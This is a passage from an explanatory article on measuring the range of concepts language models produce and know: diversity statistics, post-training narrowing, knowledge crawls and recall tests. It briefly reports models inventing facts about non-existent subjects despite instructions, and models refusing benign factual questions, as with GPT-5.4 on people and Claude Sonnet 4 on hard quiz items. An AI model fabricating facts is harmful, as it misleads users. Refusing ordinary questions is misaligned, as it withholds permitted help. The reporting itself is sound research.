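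The GPT-OSS figure consists of 27.1% programming and 24.6% mathematics. Its programming texts were also harder, with 68.2% at an advanced or expert level, compared with 27.6% for Llama. A low share of texts on a topic does not imply a lack of ability in it. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, but Kwon and Zou point out that it does not necessarily do worse than the other models on legal benchmarks.

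The style of the opening affected the topics. Conversational phrases, reasoning phrases and punctuation mostly led to mathematics and programming, while openings such as "This article presents" led to more medicine and biology. The exact wording within a style mattered much less. When the researchers split the openings into two halves, each with three openings of every style, the topic shares were nearly the same in both.

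Chat markup, which the main experiment left out, had a larger effect. Kwon and Zou gave 14 models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time." and collected 50 answers from each. With the markup, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, answers also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. When they put the markup around one of their topic-neutral openings, the output was often just a question about what the user wanted to discuss.

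*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this effect with five models and nine tasks, at the same temperature and top-p. In 41 of 45 comparisons, answers were less diverse with the full chat markup than with a bare instruction. Raising the temperature did not remove the difference.

Kwon and Zou list 123 categories with at least 50 texts each, which together make up 98.6% of the data. The list covers what the models usually write about, but any singletons and doubletons are in the other 1.4%, or about 3,400 texts. If each remaining category has fewer than 50 texts, there must be at least about 70 of them, and there could be thousands. Without the singleton and doubleton counts, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass could be anywhere from zero to 1.4%, and Chao1 can't be calculated.

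The texts are public, so another researcher could count the rare categories, but many of these would probably be artifacts of labelling. On a subset of 32,768 texts, any two of three labelling models agreed on the category only 72% to 75% of the time, even after the researchers merged variants such as "sport" and "sports".

### Product ideas from newer models and larger samples

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, returned to the earlier GPT-4 task of inventing products for college students. They scored the diversity of a set of ideas by its average cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, over all pairs. A selection of their results:

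| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four models pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas in the prompt | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 0.752 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 (February 2025) | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o at temperature 0 | 0.618 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.585 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 0.495 |
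| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

Most of the newer models produced more diverse ideas than the original GPT-4, but o3-mini's ideas were less diverse because so many were desk organizers. These models are all now well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

The pooled set contained 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Its score did not differ significantly from the students' in a statistical test. But GPT-4 Turbo alone scored only 0.007 lower than the pool, so the pool's advantage was mostly over the weaker models in it.

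Average distance is also a very poor measure of how many different ideas there are. Four completely unrelated ideas, repeated 25 times each, would have an average distance of about 0.758, slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo's hundred ideas.

Separate sessions give independent draws, but they reduced GPT-4o's diversity from 0.679 to 0.452 (bottom row of the table), probably because the model no longer had its earlier ideas in context and so could not avoid repeating them. An estimate from separate sessions would be accurate for this more repetitive way of sampling, but could be far too low for someone who plans to ask for lists of 100.

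Terwiesch and colleagues also tested whether more sampling could make up for low diversity. For each of 200 student ideas, they found the closest idea in a growing pool of GPT-4o ideas. As the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance to the closest one fell from 0.546 to 0.478, with no sign of levelling off. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

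The measure they call *coverage* is an average distance, not sample coverage or a share of the model's own ideas. Adding a thousand product ideas unlike anything the students proposed would not change it. Working out what share of the student ideas GPT-4o reached would require choosing a distance that counts as a match.

### What a pooled estimate describes

Pooling prompts or models creates a new sampler, which picks one of its components at random and then makes a draw from it. If the researcher picks component $j$ with probability $w_j$, and concept $i$ has probability $p_{ij}$ in that component, its probability in the pool is

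$$p_i = \sum_j w_j\, p_{ij}.$$

The pool can produce every concept that any of its components can, so its richness is at least that of its richest component and at most the sum of all the components' richnesses.

A pooled estimate can easily be higher than every separate one. Suppose a second prompt gives another 1,000 draws with the same frequency counts as the invented sample, so that Chao1 is 307 for each prompt. If the two samples have in common the 90 concepts seen three or more times but none of the rarer ones, the pooled catalogue has 310 concepts, 160 singletons and 60 doubletons. Chao1 is then

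$$310 + \frac{160^2}{2 \times 60} \approx 523.$$

If the samples had nothing in common, the total would be 613. The estimated missing mass is 8% in both cases, the same as for either prompt alone. The figure of 523 is for a different sampler, so it does not correct the 307.

Pooling also makes the concepts unique to one component rarer. Kwon and Zou's data contain 576 combinations of a model and an opening. If only one combination produces a concept, and does so 1% of the time, the concept has a probability of 1 in 57,600 in the pool. It would almost certainly appear in 1,000 draws from that combination, but would have less than a 2% chance of appearing in 1,000 draws from the pool.

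The definition also includes the share of texts taken from each model. Seven of the 16 models are from the Qwen family, so taking the same number of texts from each model gives Qwen 44% of the pool. A forecast from the pooled counts holds only for a further sample that draws on the models in the same proportions.

Adding more models may contribute fewer new concepts than expected. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) summarises studies, one covering more than 70 models, which found that outputs from different language models resemble each other more than outputs from different people do.

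### How post-training narrows outputs

A *base model* has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by *post-training*, which usually means training it on example answers and then rewarding the kinds of answers they want. The assistant is a different sampler, generally with a narrower range of outputs.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked diversity through the post-training of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity as the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt. The final reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the final version that answers directly kept 34%. Versions trained only with rewards, without example answers, kept 93%.

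On creative writing, the reasoning model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. If outputs are merged only when their strings match exactly, post-training could therefore appear to add concepts, even though merging by meaning would show a loss.

Part of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

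*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much characters, places, genres and other features varied in stories beginning "Once upon a time", written by Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of different sizes. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied ones. Asking for several different stories at once increased variety but did not close the gap with the base models. The estimated total number of concepts could therefore be higher for a small post-trained model than for a large one that learned more in pretraining.

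Researchers disagree about where the narrowing comes from. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that the preferences are already present in base models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave varied metaphors for time when asked to complete a plain sentence. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, 87% of its metaphors were rivers. They also tried teaching it a new metaphor, time as a sandwich. One training example had no effect, and the model started using the metaphor only after training on five to seven copies. This is good evidence that post-training can amplify an existing preference, although the experiments covered only metaphors on five topics.

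*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs are more diverse than the data they should imitate, so narrowing is not inevitable. It also found that training on examples can correct both too little and too much diversity.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found that post-training changes a model's default answers and, as it continues, makes the other answers harder to recover with a more specific prompt. They trained three models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, using everyday decisions with two possible answers. The models soon chose the favoured side almost every time on neutral prompts. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which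 answer matched the requested view. Training it only to identify the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left most of its default behaviour unchanged.

A failure in this test means the requested answer had become less likely than the alternative, so repeated sampling could still produce it. Dierking and colleagues set out the standard theory of reward training, in which the best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by an exponential function of its reward and then rescales. Every answer the base model could give therefore keeps a probability above zero.

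Truncation can still remove an answer that post-training has made rare. If post-training raised concept A in the six-concept example from 50% to 85% and reduced the others in proportion, top-p sampling at 0.9 and $T = 1$ would leave only A and B, instead of the four concepts it left before.

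## From countable outputs to absorbed knowledge

Truncation can stop a sampler from producing a concept the model has learned, so the number of concepts a sampler can produce may differ from the number the model has absorbed. Treating the two numbers as equal requires assuming that every counted output is true or names something real, that naming a thing shows knowledge of it, and that anything absorbed has a noticeable chance of appearing in a sample.

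Suppose a share $r$ of the sampler's $N$ concepts are real, the model knows something about a share $k$ of those, and the sampler can produce a share $s$ of everything the model has absorbed. The number absorbed is then

$$A = \frac{N r k}{s},$$

which equals $N$ only if $rk = s$. Take the Chao1 figure of 307 for the invented sample, with $r = 0.85$ and $k = 0.75$. If $s$ is 0.9, the model has absorbed about 217 concepts. If $s$ is 0.35, the share of known memorised passages that sampling recovered from GPT-Neo 6B, it has absorbed about 559.

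### Invented concepts

Some of the largest counts come from knowledge crawls. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, ran one on GPT-4.1, starting from the engineer Vannevar Bush and continuing through ten layers of linked entities. In 18 days, at a cost of $14,136, the crawl produced 100 million statements about 6.1 million entities. The team then checked samples against web search results:

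| | Confirmed | Plausible | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 85.3% | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Statements | 75.5% | 5.0% | 19.5% (judged false) |

The statement figures come from an automatic check of 1,000 random statements. A manual check of 100 found 75% true and 14% false. By these figures, about 5.2 million of the 6.1 million entity names refer to something a web search can confirm. The rest include inventions and probably real things the search missed.

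In an earlier crawl, described in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o-mini kept inventing names by adding numbers, as in "Agent 71" and "Agent 72". Such a series has no natural end, and each name is likely to appear only once, so the series adds singletons. The answer about one invented name can also introduce more invented names.

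Models do not reliably decline such requests. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked three models for facts about 100 things that do not exist, such as the Dresden underground railway and the "National Archive of Future Events". They instructed the models to return an empty list for any unknown subject. GPT-5.4 still produced statements for 22 of the 100, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

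Inventions are probably most common among rare concepts, which have the greatest effect on estimates of how many remain unseen. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that a model's recall of scholarly references improves with its size and with how often the topic appears in training data. When both are low enough, the model fills in a template with made-up references.

Checking outputs against a register removes inventions, but it also removes real concepts that the register lacks. Suppose 20 of the 80 singletons in the invented sample are inventions, and a register lists all the real concepts seen three or more times but only half of those seen once or twice:

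| Concepts kept | Catalogue | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 80 | 30 | 307 |
| Real ones | 180 | 60 | 30 | 240 |
| Real ones in the register | 135 | 30 | 15 | 165 |

The inventions raise the estimated minimum from 240 to 307, and the gaps in the register lower it from 240 to 165.

Gaps of this size are realistic. Only 43% of the entities in the GPT-4.1 crawl are in Wikidata, so keeping only those would discard about half of the entities that a web search can confirm. In the tenth layer of the GPT-4o-mini crawl, a web search could confirm about 70% of entities, but only a little over 20% were in Wikidata.

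Web checks also miss real facts. Giordano and Razniewski tested their checker on statements from its own reference material. It confirmed 91.5% of the statements from Wikipedia but only 56.2% of those from other web pages, partly because its search step missed relevant passages and partly because some of the web statements were poor. It rarely accepted false statements, confirming only 2.2% of Wikipedia facts in which the researchers had replaced one part with the matching part of another fact.

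Many outputs therefore remain undecided. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. The companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), reports that in a random sample of claims from these articles, 68.4% were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were unverifiable. The share of claims that are true could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so a count of true claims would be uncertain by almost a third even with a perfect merging rule.

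The 6.1 million entities from the GPT-4.1 crawl probably also include duplicates, so the number of different entities would be lower even before removing any invented ones. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) points out that earlier knowledge bases built from language models largely identify entities by their names, and the GPT-4o-mini crawl lists the river Elbe under five different names. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* explains that such duplicates arise because language models have no built-in representation of entities.

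### Naming something without knowing much about it

A model's ability to name a real thing is weak evidence that it knows much about it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes years of asking new models about Hackergame, a Chinese hacking contest. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. Counting the contests each model can name would give both models the same credit for Hackergame.

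Li also compared how often models could name an entity and how often they knew when it was founded or opened. The entities are grouped by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them:

| Language editions | Average success with names | Average success with years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6 to 15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

The gap is widest for famous entities. Li attributes this to text that repeats a famous bridge's name thousands of times but seldom mentions the year it opened.

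Knowledge of a single fact can also be partial. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about obscure subjects, each with several correct answers. The largest Qwen3.5 model gave at least one correct answer to 91.5% of the questions but a complete answer to only 32.3%. The best open model gave complete answers to 52.4%.

The GPT-4o-mini crawl has a similar gap between entities and statements. Web search confirmed 74% of the entities but only 31% of the statements about them. Another 61% of the statements were plausible, so the low figure partly reflects how hard it is to find evidence for obscure details. Relations between entities also seldom appear in both directions. Only 8,000 of the 318,000 statements that one person is married to another have a counterpart that starts from the other spouse.

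Whether a model "knows" a concept it has named depends on how demanding the standard is. A researcher can choose a standard, such as stating a theorem correctly, and test the model on a random sample of the real concepts in the catalogue. If the model passes for 75 out of 100, $k$ is about 75%, give or take eight percentage points. The sample should include singletons, since a model may well pass less often on concepts it rarely mentions.

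### Facts that are stored but not readily recalled

The assumption that absorbed facts will turn up in a sample is the hardest to test by sampling, because a sample can't show whether the model never learned a missing fact or seldom states it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues separated these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) by asking about each fact in several ways. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions for each and collected eight answers per question from 13 models, with and without *thinking*, the text a model can generate before its final answer.

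One of the facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The researchers tested whether a model had *encoded* a fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, then asking it either to continue the text or to answer a question. The fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers were correct on either task. It counted as *known* if the model passed the same threshold on each of four questions without the passage. Two were differently worded questions about where Oasis first played, and two were about which band first played at the Boardwalk.

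By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third without thinking, and still failed on 11% to 12% with thinking. Among models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled.

Rare facts were much harder to recall than to encode. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages:

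| | Most visited | Least visited |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

The definitions account for some of the gap between encoding and recall, because a fact must pass only one of two tests to count as encoded but all four to count as known. If each fact had an independent 92% chance of passing each test, 99% of facts would count as encoded but only 72% as known. However, the definitions can't explain why recall falls so much more than encoding for rare facts, or why GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction but 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were generally no harder, so the models could often recognise answers that they failed to produce.

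The result suggests that $s$ is well below 1. A direct question points to one fact and an open prompt does not, so facts that models fail to recall when asked directly are probably even rarer in free samples. But a recall failure here means that no more than half of the answers to at least one question were correct, so some of these facts would still appear if a researcher repeated the question often enough.

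*Beyond Questions* tests something closer to free sampling. Giordano and Razniewski asked 20 models in September and October 2026 to list all the facts they knew about a given subject. They built a set of 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia and used 500 of them in the main test. For each subject they collected reference facts from its Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents, about 110 facts on average. *Precision* is the share of a model's statements that the references support, and *recall* is the share of reference facts that its statements cover. A selection of the results:

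| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.4% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% |

No model covered more than 35% of the reference facts. The models may not have absorbed all the rest, since some of those facts may never have been in their training data. The prompt also suggested giving only five to ten facts for less popular subjects, far fewer than the references usually contain. People agreed with the automatic judge on only 75% of the recall decisions they checked.

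The experiments that varied the settings are better evidence of unstated knowledge, because each comparison used a single model. When Claude Opus 4.6 moved from low to high reasoning effort, its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%. It returned an empty list for 15 of the 500 subjects instead of 90, and gave about 23 statements per subject instead of 11. Its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%, so some of the extra statements were wrong. More effort made little difference to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4's recall rose from 20.7% to 27.4% when the prompt suggested larger numbers of facts.

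A model may also withhold answers on certain topics. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that the model abstained deliberately, possibly because of safety training. A low count in one subject does not show that the model learned little about it, and the same applies to Kwon and Zou's finding that GPT-OSS rarely writes about law.

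The amount a model says about one subject can vary between identical requests. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. It gave about 21 statements each in 52 runs and about 38 each in 32 others. Together, the 52 shorter answers contained 79 different statements, although some were paraphrases of others.

### Estimates from question sets

A researcher can instead write questions and measure how many a model answers correctly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses this approach to estimate the size of a model when its developer keeps the size secret. Li argues that better training can make reasoning more efficient, but that storing an arbitrary fact, such as the year a university opened, requires some minimum number of parameters.

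The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Among 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li used this relationship to convert the scores of closed models into parameter counts. In the first version, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reproduced the analysis and found two main problems. First, the code raised negative scores in any tier to zero, although the original paper said it did not. Small models guess more and lose more points for wrong answers, so this raised their scores most. Scores therefore rose more slowly with model size, and a high score implied a much larger model. Second, 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted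 only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters.

The critics did not consider 1.5 trillion reliable either, and took the difference as evidence of how sensitive the method is. Li replied that estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion under twelve combinations of settings, and conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and gives GPT-5.5 a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Other findings held up better. In every version that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and newer open models scored no higher than older ones of the same size.

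Question sets can also miss knowledge that a model doesn't state. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on Li's test, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the older model refused 15%. Li therefore treats the size estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

Neither the scores nor the parameter counts give a number of concepts. Li chose 200 questions per tier and assigned most of them to tiers according to which reference models could answer them, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that a model knows 70% of any natural set of facts. Storage capacity gives only a loose upper limit on how many statements a model can hold. If an unofficial estimate of eight billion parameters is right, the GPT-4o-mini crawl found one statement for every 79 parameters. Hu and colleagues cite theoretical work that implies a limit of about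 one statement per four parameters, which would allow roughly two billion statements, about twenty times what the crawl found.

If questions are a random sample from a defined list, the answers can be used to estimate how many items on the list a model knows. The reference sources for KnowSum contain 2,558 items with "theorem" in the name. If a model correctly stated 120 out of 200 chosen at random, it could probably state between about 1,360 and 1,710 of the whole list. This range requires no assumption about how often the model mentions theorems unprompted, but it doesn't cover theorems outside the list.

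### What free sampling can find

That limitation is the main argument for free sampling. Hu and colleagues argue that question sets suffer from *availability bias* because they test only knowledge that the experimenters anticipated. The GPT-4o-mini crawl produced 84,000 statements about art styles and 24,000 about hobbies. Questions drawn from Wikidata would have missed all of these statements because Wikidata has no matching property for either topic.

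Asking a model to write the questions doesn't solve this. Li asked GPT-5 for questions at several levels of difficulty, but about 82% fell into the two easiest tiers whatever the prompt requested. Li had to use outside databases for harder questions, and those have their own errors and gaps. Free sampling also starts with what the model readily mentions, but a crawl can follow those answers to obscure subjects. Many of the entities in even the deepest layer of the GPT-4o-mini crawl were real.

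Supporters can also argue that the estimates measure *accessible* knowledge, the part a user is likely to get. For someone who wants a list of product ideas, an idea the model never suggests is of little use. Some evidence suggests that free answers reflect real differences in knowledge. In *Beyond Questions*, a combined score for precision and recall correlated at 0.81 with the logarithm of model size across ten open models. GPT-5.4's recall also rose with the popularity of the subject, from 24.2% for the least popular group to 38.7% for the most popular.

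This is a reasonable defence as long as "accessible" refers to a particular prompt and settings. Claude Opus 4.6's recall nearly doubled with more reasoning effort, so the model has no single amount of accessible knowledge. Comparisons between models are even less reliable. KnowSum's estimate for theorems was far higher for a small Llama model than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably because Claude repeated the same famous ones.

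### Wording that matches the evidence

The next table shows what a researcher could report from some of the results above. For the first three rows, the prompt, settings and merging rule belong in the same sentence as the number.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Chao1 from all outputs | "The sampler can produce at least about 307 concepts, some of which may be invented." |
| Chao1 after removing inventions | "The sampler can produce at least about 240 real concepts." |
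| Chao1 after a register check | "The sampler can produce at least about 165 concepts that this register lists." |
| Follow-up questions | "The model could correctly explain about 75% of the real concepts it named." |
| Random questions from a list | "The model can probably state between 1,360 and 1,710 of the 2,558 theorems on this list." |
| The GPT-4.1 crawl | "One crawl produced 6.1 million entity names, and a web search could confirm about 85% of them." |

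The "at least" claim is subject to random error in Chao1 and assumes that the merging rule has not created many false singletons. None of these results supports the claim that the model knows only 307 concepts, which would require evidence that it stores no others.

A claim that the model "has absorbed at least" some number of concepts is safer if it counts only the 180 real concepts already in the catalogue. If the model can explain 75% of those, it has absorbed at least about 135. Applying the 75% to all 240 real concepts would give 180, but 60 of the 240 are unseen, so nobody can ask follow-up questions about them. The model may know less about these than about the ones it named.
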